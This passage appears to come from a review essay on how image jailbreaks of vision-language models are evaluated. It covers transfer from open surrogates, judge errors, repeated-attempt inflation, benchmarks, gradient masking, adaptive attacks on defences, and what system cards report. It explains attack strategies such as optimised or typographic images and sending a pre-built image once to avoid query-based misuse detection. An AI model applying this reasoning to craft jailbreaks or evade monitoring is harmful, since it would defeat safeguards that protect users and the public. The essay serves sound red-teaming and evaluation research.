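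A blank image is a minimal control. An optimised image also looks noisy and unusual, so a random image with the same amount of noise is a stricter control. Another option is to shuffle small blocks of the optimised image, which keeps its colours and most of its texture but breaks up any larger pattern. For a readable-content jailbreak, the appropriate comparison is the same words typed out.

### What the attacker knows about the target

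"Black-box" means only that the attacker lacked the target's weights. Of the 65 works tabulated in the survey by Jain and colleagues, 4 assume partial knowledge of the model and another 9 mix several levels of access. Black-box attacks also differ greatly in how much feedback they get from the target.

With no access to the target, the attacker finishes the image before sending anything to it. This is the only case in which a success is due purely to transfer. With a few queries, the attacker can try several finished images and keep the best. With labelled outcomes, the attacker records which earlier images the target refused or answered and learns from them what will work, as in *Jailbreak Connectivity*. With many queries, the attacker can estimate how small changes to the image affect the target's replies and optimise against the target directly, so a surrogate provides little more than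 a starting point.

All four are realistic in some situations, but they answer different questions. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what happens when an attacker has no access to other companies' products. The operator of a chatbot with millions of accounts has to assume that attackers can send many queries. A paper can be useful to both if it reports how many queries the attacker sent to each target before the final test and what the attacker learned from them.

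Feedback from the target models can also shape an attack unintentionally. A team that tries ten settings, checks each on the target models and publishes the best has used the targets to choose the attack. To avoid this, the team can choose the settings on one group of models, fix the image, and only then run it on another group, just as machine-learning researchers keep test data separate from the data they use to choose settings.

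### Who decides what counts as a success

The cheapest judge, a list of refusal phrases, ignores whether the reply contains anything harmful or relevant, as Angell and colleagues point out. Souly and colleagues proposed a graded alternative, StrongREJECT, in which a language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

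score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but has no useful content. A reply that is fairly specific (0.75) but only half convincing (0.5) scores 0.625.

To test it against people, the team paid five labellers to rate 1,361 replies that four text models gave to 17 jailbreak methods. One model had extra training to remove its refusals, so that the set would contain enough harmful answers. The table compares several judges with the median human rating. Average error is on the 0-to-1 scale, and a positive figure means the judge scored replies higher than people did on average. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of jailbreak methods matched the human ranking on GPT-3.5, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

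| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating how harmful the reply is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Scoring replies by matching refusal phrases overrated the average reply by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the wrong order, so its errors do not cancel out when comparing two attacks.

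Souly and colleagues attribute much of this to a side effect of jailbreaks, which tend to make a model less capable as well as more willing to comply. They tested 37 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o using harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. The methods that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to lower its exam scores the most. One published jailbreak, which translates the request into Scots Gaelic, had a reported success rate of 43 per cent on GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce that result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

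Those tests come from the team that designed StrongREJECT, but a later comparison broadly supports them. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies from text models. On the larger set, StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5 per cent of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3 per cent. JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, had the highest agreement, at 92.3 per cent. Its developers had also created that set, but JADES ranked first on the other set too.

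The second set shows how a plausible ASR can rest on poor judgements. It contains 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark, had a precision of 64.7 per cent. Together with its other published scores, this implies that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. Its ASR would be 26 per cent, close to the 22 per cent from human judgements, even though more than a third of the successes it counted were failures.

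### How a judge's errors affect the gain

It may seem that errors of this kind disappear once a baseline is subtracted. Let p be the true share of requests answered, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured ASR = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and, if s and f are the same with and without the attack,

measured gain = (s − f) × true gain

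A judge with constant error rates therefore makes the gain look smaller. With s = 95 per cent and f = 30 per cent, target A from the worked example would appear to go from 33 to 59 per cent, a gain of 26 points instead of the true 40.

The attack can change f, the share of failed attempts that the judge wrongly counts as successes. A plain refusal is easy to recognise, but a model under attack often agrees and then rambles, which can fool a careless judge. Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) on target A is 5 per cent with or without the image, and f is 5 per cent for replies to plain requests but 30 per cent for replies to the attack. The image would then seem to raise the ASR from about 10 to 33 per cent, despite having no real effect. Something similar happened when Chen and colleagues used refusal phrases to score replies from Qwen-VL-Chat.

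Images complicate scoring further, and Souly and colleagues say it is unclear whether their benchmark suits multimodal models. Weng and colleagues scored every reply with both GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier. The two gave similar results for optimised images, but for FigStep, GPT-4 counted 51.7 per cent of replies as successes and the classifier counted 25.1 per cent. The team suspects that models often describe the harmful text in the picture without acting on it, which GPT-4 counted as unsafe. GPT-4's instructions included the reply but not the request, so it could not check whether the reply answered the request.

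Agreement between two automatic judges is not enough either. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) reports an ASR of 82.0 per cent on GPT-4o with GPT-4o itself as the judge, and 81.1 per cent when a model from another developer judged the same replies. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not biased for or against its own replies, but both judges could be making the same mistakes. A team can measure those mistakes by having people label a random sample of replies from each run, with and without the attack, and reporting f for each.

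### Repeated attempts and small samples

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a single reply is a weak measurement. Angell and colleagues note that even at the setting that should always select the most likely next word, GPT-4 has given varying replies. Drawing several replies solves this problem but raises another, because a team can report either their average or the best of them. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

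1 − (1 − p)^k

A request with a 5 per cent chance of success per try has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred.

Repeated attempts can also exaggerate a gain. If an image raises the success rate per try from 5 to 8 per cent, the gain is 3 points on one try but about 17 points over ten, from 40 to 57 per cent. On a weakly guarded model, repeated attempts can instead hide a gain. An increase from 50 to 80 per cent per try vanishes over ten tries, because at least one try almost always succeeds at either rate. The baseline must have the same number of tries as the attack, and a paper should also report the single-try rate.

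These figures assume that every request has the same chance of success, but a model may always answer some requests and never answer others. If an average of 5 per cent means that 5 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, ten tries still give 5 per cent. The true result lies between 5 and 40 per cent, and a team has to measure it.

Trying different attacks has a similar effect. Souly and colleagues compared attack methods on three models. No single method had an average score above 0.74 on any of them, but an attacker who picked the best method for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on each model.

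Extra replies per request do not make up for too few requests. Ten replies to each of 300 requests produce 3,000 judgements but cover only 300 requests, and the effective number is smaller if many requests share a topic. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, so a model's response to that one topic can shift the overall result by almost 5 percentage points. They calculate that their 313 requests give a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points either way, at 90 per cent confidence.

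These margins don't account for the choice of image or target. A method may produce a good image from one random start and a bad one from another, as seems to have happened to Niu and colleagues, and a test of a single image won't reveal this however many requests it uses. A claim about "unseen models" based on five targets has a sample size of five, and effectively fewer if three of them come from the same family.

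### What the benchmarks standardise

A shared benchmark could fix many of these choices in advance. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024) was an early attempt and included some requests with images, but later work on VLMs has used its text requests and classifier more. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, lists several newer datasets and recommends combining them because they vary in coverage and label quality. It also says that such datasets let researchers measure transferability. In addition to the requests these datasets supply, a transfer score needs a fixed surrogate, an attack made only on that surrogate, and a set of targets.

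Three benchmarks come closer to a complete test procedure for images. The newest is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*.

| | MMJ-Bench (2024) | OmniSafeBench-MM (2025) | MMJailBench (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 6 | 13 | Combinations of wording, picture and typed or pictured instruction |
| Models | 6 open | 18, open and closed | 16, open and closed |
| Success | Yes or no, from two judges | Reply must be harmful, relevant and detailed | At least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, judged by GPT-5 |
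| Control conditions | Typed request, blank image | None in the main results | Irrelevant images in some tests |
| Surrogates | Yes, but they vary by target | Not for transfer | None |
| Separate transfer score | No | No | No |

Of the three, only MMJ-Bench tests optimised images on models other than their surrogates. Readers can work out transfer results from its individual figures, as in the table above, but not from its averages. The averages for Qi's method combine results from two surrogates, MiniGPT-4 for most targets and InstructBLIP for MiniGPT-4, and the averages for Niu's method include results on the surrogates themselves.

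Jia and colleagues included attacks designed to transfer, but reported results for all five of their white-box attacks on only one model, the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. Their strict rule for success greatly affects the scores. Niu's method scored 15.4 per cent on that model under this rule, compared with 60.0 per cent in MMJ-Bench, which used the HarmBench classifier. The two benchmarks also use different requests, so judging doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the size of the gap shows that an attack success rate means little outside the benchmark that produced it.

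MMJailBench has the best design for showing which part of an attack matters. Each of its 272 harmful aims appears in six kinds of wording, with five kinds of picture, and with the instruction either typed or shown in an image, for a total of 16,320 test cases. Wang and colleagues found that wording made the most difference and that showing the instruction as an image did not consistently help. The average attack success rate ranged from 2.2 per cent on GPT-5, which was also the judge, to 78.4 per cent on GLM-4.6V.

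Wang and colleagues also correct for models that misread the input:

conditional ASR = successes / (all requests − requests the model misunderstood)

If a model misreads 120 of 300 pictures and gives harmful answers to 45 of the others, its ASR is 15 per cent (45 of 300) but its conditional ASR is 25 per cent (45 of 180). ASR describes the present risk, while conditional ASR is a better guide to what might happen once the model reads more accurately. As in the tests by Liu and colleagues, some of the apparent safety in MMJ-Bench was misreading. InstructBLIP just repeated the text in FigStep's picture, and MiniGPT-4 replied that it could not generate images.

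The organisers of such a benchmark could add a transfer score without new attacks. They could name a few open surrogates, ask each team to submit a finished image with its wording, and run it on targets that the team had not seen, with several models at each distance. They would then publish the four runs for every target. On closed systems, the baseline and the attack would have to run on the same day, because a developer can change a model or its filters at any time.

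## Transfer as a criterion for closed frontier models

Much of the research on image jailbreaks focuses mainly on whether an attack transfers. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how hard it is to get harmful help from the finished product by any route. In their published tests, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute concentrate on this broader question and give transfer little attention.

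### What a transferable image would give an attacker

According to Jain and colleagues, attackers who lack a model's gradients can instead query the target or transfer an attack from another model. Queries leave traces that the model's provider can look for. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI lists offline detection of misuse among its protections, alongside the model's refusals and the classifiers around it. An attacker who sends 2,000 variants of a picture with the same forbidden request could be caught on any of them, whereas an attacker who finished the image on another model might need to send it only once if it transfers.

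A transferable image would also spread easily. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models, expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts to develop a strong jailbreak (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, presented in a December factsheet by the UK government, 2025). A finished image would remove most of that difference, because a novice can copy a file. It would also expose every product it worked on at the same time, and each company could repair only its own.

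Attackers can easily find capable open models to use as surrogates. AISI, drawing on outside data, estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. A good surrogate must also process images similarly to the target model. If models become more alike as they improve, a small capability gap helps the attacker.

The small gap also limits what an attacker gains from a closed model. AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals, so a person who wants harmful instructions can ask an open model instead. Attacking a closed model is worth the trouble only if it can give help that open models can't yet give. The newest closed models may offer a great deal of such help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and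 exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

Other attackers target a particular product. Someone who wants to embarrass a cinema, for example, has to make the cinema's own chatbot reveal a film's ending, and jailbreaking an open model wouldn't achieve that. Transfer stays useful to these attackers however good open models become.

### Transfer tests and hidden gradients

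Researchers who study image classifiers have another use for transfer, which is to check whether a defence really works. Some defences stop gradient descent from finding an attack but leave the underlying weakness in place. This is gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the picture reaches a classifier f:

g(x) = f(round(x))

A tiny change to a pixel usually does not change round(x), so the gradient of g is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to improve an attack. But f is as easy to fool as before. A picture optimised on f alone, or on a similar surrogate, may well survive the rounding and fool g too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that several published defences had relied on effects of this kind. In their 2019 guidelines for testing defences, Carlini and other researchers recommended transfer attacks as one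 way to detect the problem.

The check works because an attacker with more access can always fall back on the methods of one with less. For the strongest attacker at each level,

ASR with no access ≤ ASR with queries ≤ ASR with weights

Suppose a developer optimises images directly against its own defended model and reaches an attack success rate of 5 per cent, while images made on an open surrogate reach 40 per cent against the same model. A direct attack should succeed at least as often as a transferred one, so the developer's attack must have been weak, and the 5 per cent is not a measure of the model's robustness.

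If the transferred images fail too, that does not settle whether the gradients are masked. Such a failure was at least weak evidence against masking in classifiers, where transfer is common, but ordinary optimised images seldom transfer between VLMs, so failure is expected whether or not the gradients are masked.

The check for gradient masking also requires the target's gradients, which only the developer of a closed model has. An outsider who tries an image on GPT-5 has no white-box result to compare it with. Gradient masking is therefore a good reason for developers to include transferred images in their own tests, but not a reason for outsiders to judge a closed model by transfer.

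### What a failed transfer leaves open

A low value on the left of the inequality does not limit how high the other two can be. When an image made on an open model fails on a closed one, the result applies only to attackers who use that method and that surrogate and never look at the target's answers.

Research on text attacks shows that tests using a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model processes for someone else). The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most rates rose above 90 per cent. In a competition the team ran with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded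 in none.

These results concern text, and the team tested each defence alone, whereas commercial products combine several. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A determined attacker can reach the 90 per cent figure, but most attackers would do worse. Still, the original tests misled because they used fixed attacks, and the same problem applies to images. An image optimised on a surrogate does not change when it is sent to the target, and a pure transfer attacker learns nothing if the target refuses.

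Closed products also have parts that an open surrogate lacks. In simplified form, an attack on a model with filters around it succeeds at the rate

P(model complies) × P(filters miss the answer, given that the model complies)

Suppose an image makes the model behind a product comply with 40 per cent of harmful requests, and the product's filters miss 5 per cent of the resulting answers. The attack then succeeds 2 per cent of the time. An outsider would probably report that the image hardly transferred, although it transferred well to the model and the filters blocked most of the answers. This matters because companies sometimes offer the same model in several ways, and AISI warns that interfaces without certain safeguards can introduce further vulnerabilities. An image that fails in the main product might work unchanged on such an interface.

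An attacker who optimises an image on an open model without filters cannot reduce the chance that a closed model's filters catch the answer, because the optimisation does not include them. An attacker who can query the closed model can try to work out which layer blocked the request and change the attack accordingly. Filters therefore probably protect better against transferred images than against attackers who adapt.

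Attacks that use readable content need no surrogate model, so tests with transferred images can miss them. Even if Gemini 3 Flash had resisted every transferred image, Google would not have learned from that result that the model answers almost every request sent in Azulay and colleagues' coded pictures.

### What the system cards report

When developers release a model, they publish a system card that describes its safety tests. The table shows how tests of harmful image inputs and of jailbreaks changed between OpenAI's cards for GPT-4V and GPT-6 Astra, which are three years apart.

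| Test | What the model received | Did the attack adapt to the model? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2023), screenshots | Text requests that it should refuse, shown as pictures | No | 100% refused, with the refusal system switched on |
| GPT-4V (2023), illicit advice | Requests for illicit advice | No | 97.2% refused |
| Astra (2026), image inputs | Disallowed requests that combine text and images | No | Generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
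| Astra (2026), fixed jailbreaks | Prompts written to defeat GPT models | No | Higher refusal rates than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra (2026), conversations | Several turns from an attacker that reacts to the answers | Yes | Better than earlier models |

The GPT-4V card and the vision and jailbreak sections of the Astra card don't report testing either model with images optimised on another model or on the model itself.

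OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) focuses mainly on readable content. OpenAI turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether old attacks would work as images. It also took harmful prompts from its text tests and replaced some of the words with pictures of what they stood for. It then trained the model on requests altered in the same way, so the 97.2 per cent refusal rate probably applies to requests fairly similar to those in training. As a further protection, OpenAI ran a text-recognition tool over uploaded images and checked any words it found.

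The card cites the study by Qi and colleagues as a source on jailbreaks that place some of their reasoning inside a picture, although Qi and colleagues optimised pixels. The card also has a heading about "transfer benefits", which refers to the safety measures that GPT-4V inherited from GPT-4, not to attacks.

The perfect score on screenshots was for a fixed set of requests. The FigStep variant designed to evade such text checks succeeded against GPT-4V on 70 per cent of a different set of requests, with five tries for each. The two results are compatible, and Nasr and colleagues later found a similar difference for text defences.

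By 2026 OpenAI had added an adaptive test, but it does not describe the test as using images. The Astra card covers vision under general safety and jailbreaks under robustness, the same division as in the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Optimised image jailbreaks are relevant to both sections, but the Astra card does not include them in either. The card's vision tests date from the release of ChatGPT Agent and measure how often the model responds safely. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, but OpenAI reports that the difference is not statistically significant.

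The fixed jailbreak test is the closest these sections come to measuring transfer. Attacker models were instructed to write prompts that would get past GPT models, and OpenAI then ran those prompts on Astra. The prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. A high refusal rate on this test could mean that Astra is hard to jailbreak or that attacks on its predecessors do not transfer to it.

Suppose two models each comply with 5 per cent of all possible attack prompts, but a prompt that defeats one is no more likely than any other to defeat the second. A tester collects prompts that defeat the first model and runs them on both. The first model complies nearly every time and the second about 5 per cent of the time. The second looks almost twenty times safer, but an attacker who worked on it directly would find just as many prompts that succeed.

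OpenAI acknowledges that low refusal rates for the older models are expected, because the prompts were meant to defeat them. It also took half the prompts in each set from an attacker not used in Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but the prompts were still aimed at other models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports refusal rates of 91.5 per cent for Astra and 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cyber jailbreaks. If the company assembled that set in the same way, part of the difference may also come from jailbreaks failing to transfer to Astra.

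The conversation test avoids this weakness because the attackers work on Astra itself and adjust to its answers. The scoring is also strict, since the model passes for a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test and the fixed one without its production classifiers, so the results describe the model rather than the product.

The Astra card also includes an outside test of prompt injection that resembles a transfer test. Gray Swan, a company that organises attack competitions, replayed 1,810 attacks from contests held between January and April 2026. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 per cent on Astra with its safeguards enabled and 27.0 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra came out in September, so the contestants had presumably written the attacks against other models. The card does not break down the results by original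 target, so readers cannot calculate a transfer rate from them.

OpenAI has continued to publish. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists later documents for related models, including GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests more safely on its website, claude.ai, than through the programming interface without a system prompt, because the website adds written safety instructions. The same image could therefore get different results on the two, so a researcher who reports that an image did or did not transfer to Claude Opus 5 needs to say whether the test used the website or the programming interface.

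Outside evaluators also rely on fixed attacks. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models from several developers. It combines existing benchmarks with established jailbreak attacks and examines text, image understanding and image generation. This protocol allows the models to be compared on equal terms, but it doesn't measure how well any of them would resist an attacker who adapts.

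### "Universal" jailbreaks of a single system

AISI and Anthropic call a jailbreak universal when it works on many requests to one system, not when it works on many models. AISI has found such jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested. It reports that they reliably extract forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. That is a demanding standard, because Souly and colleagues measured a loss of competence in jailbroken models.

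If every system fails, a yes-or-no result can't show which is safer. AISI therefore measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider this kind of effort.

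Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI stresses that progress is uneven. Some recent systems can still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Within a single system, it is often much easier to get answers to requests outside biological misuse. A summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks as working across a range of request categories, but the times in the comparison apply to only one category, which is among the most heavily defended.

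The 10-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, while the 7-hour attack was new. The time an expert needs therefore depends partly on whether an already published attack works on the system at hand. If the new attack transferred to other companies' systems, publishing it could cut the time needed to attack them from hours to minutes. AISI does not discuss this effect of transfer and reports no test of the new attack on those systems.

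The safeguards section of AISI's report does not mention images. Elsewhere, the report describes tests in which AISI gave models photographs of laboratory problems to solve. In mid-2025, a model outperformed human experts on these tests for the first time. The report therefore contains evidence that frontier models understand images very well, but none about whether images make those models easier to jailbreak.

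AISI also compared models' capability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation). It concludes that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. This bears on why transferred images fail on the largest models. If effort matters more than capability, larger surrogates may help less than Cui and colleagues expect. The comparison is indirect, because people made the competition attacks, which were not optimised images.

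Anthropic's work on universal jailbreaks concerns the filters around a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such defence, which people attacked for thousands of hours. Its grading instructions are stricter than those in most studies of transfer. They list the topics a full answer should contain, and a reply must cover a minimum number of them. The judge also considers technical depth and whether the reply offers concrete steps. The instructions apply only to the answer's text, so researchers could use the same method for image jailbreaks.

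In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the second version of the defence, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system. All three outside organisations worked on the guarded system itself. This version also includes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An attacker working on an open surrogate, which has no such probes, can't tell how a finished image will affect them.

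### Research questions and release decisions

Transfer deserves its central place in research on optimised images. Researchers with access to the weights have jailbroken nearly every open VLM they have attacked with such images, so another white-box success adds little. Testing the image on other models is more informative because it helps researchers estimate what an attacker without access to the weights can do and find out whether separately developed models share weaknesses.

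The wider literature on jailbreaks does not treat transfer as central. Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of access, all of which let the attacker query the target. They do not consider an attacker with no access, for whom transfer matters most. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 by running an attacker model directly against each with 7,826 harmful requests. These researchers want to know how a particular system fails, and attacking that system directly gives them a better answer.

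The published evidence does not support the claim that transfer is a central criterion in release decisions. OpenAI's tests use fixed prompts and adaptive attackers, and AISI measures the time experts need to find a jailbreak. OpenAI also reports improving its classifiers against universal jailbreaks that automated testing found on its own system. This focus on direct attacks is mostly sensible, because a developer has the model's weights and unlimited queries and can run stronger attacks than any outsider with a surrogate. However, this evidence comes from a few organisations, and companies may run tests that they don't publish.

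The Astra card's vision and jailbreak sections describe no tests with transferred images or with images optimised directly against the model. Leaving out transferred images would matter little if developers reported direct optimisation. A developer could run both tests. Direct optimisation, with the filters on and off, would show the worst case and how much the filters contribute. Open VLMs almost always fail this test, so the attack success rate without filters might well be close to 100 per cent. Testing with images made on current open models would then give a better idea of what outsiders can already do.

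The second test would require few resources, and a successful attack would be strong evidence of a problem, because attackers with more access could do at least as well. If the attack failed, that would be much weaker evidence that the model was safe. That evidence would also go out of date as new open models and methods appeared, so the developer would have to repeat the test for as long as the product was available.
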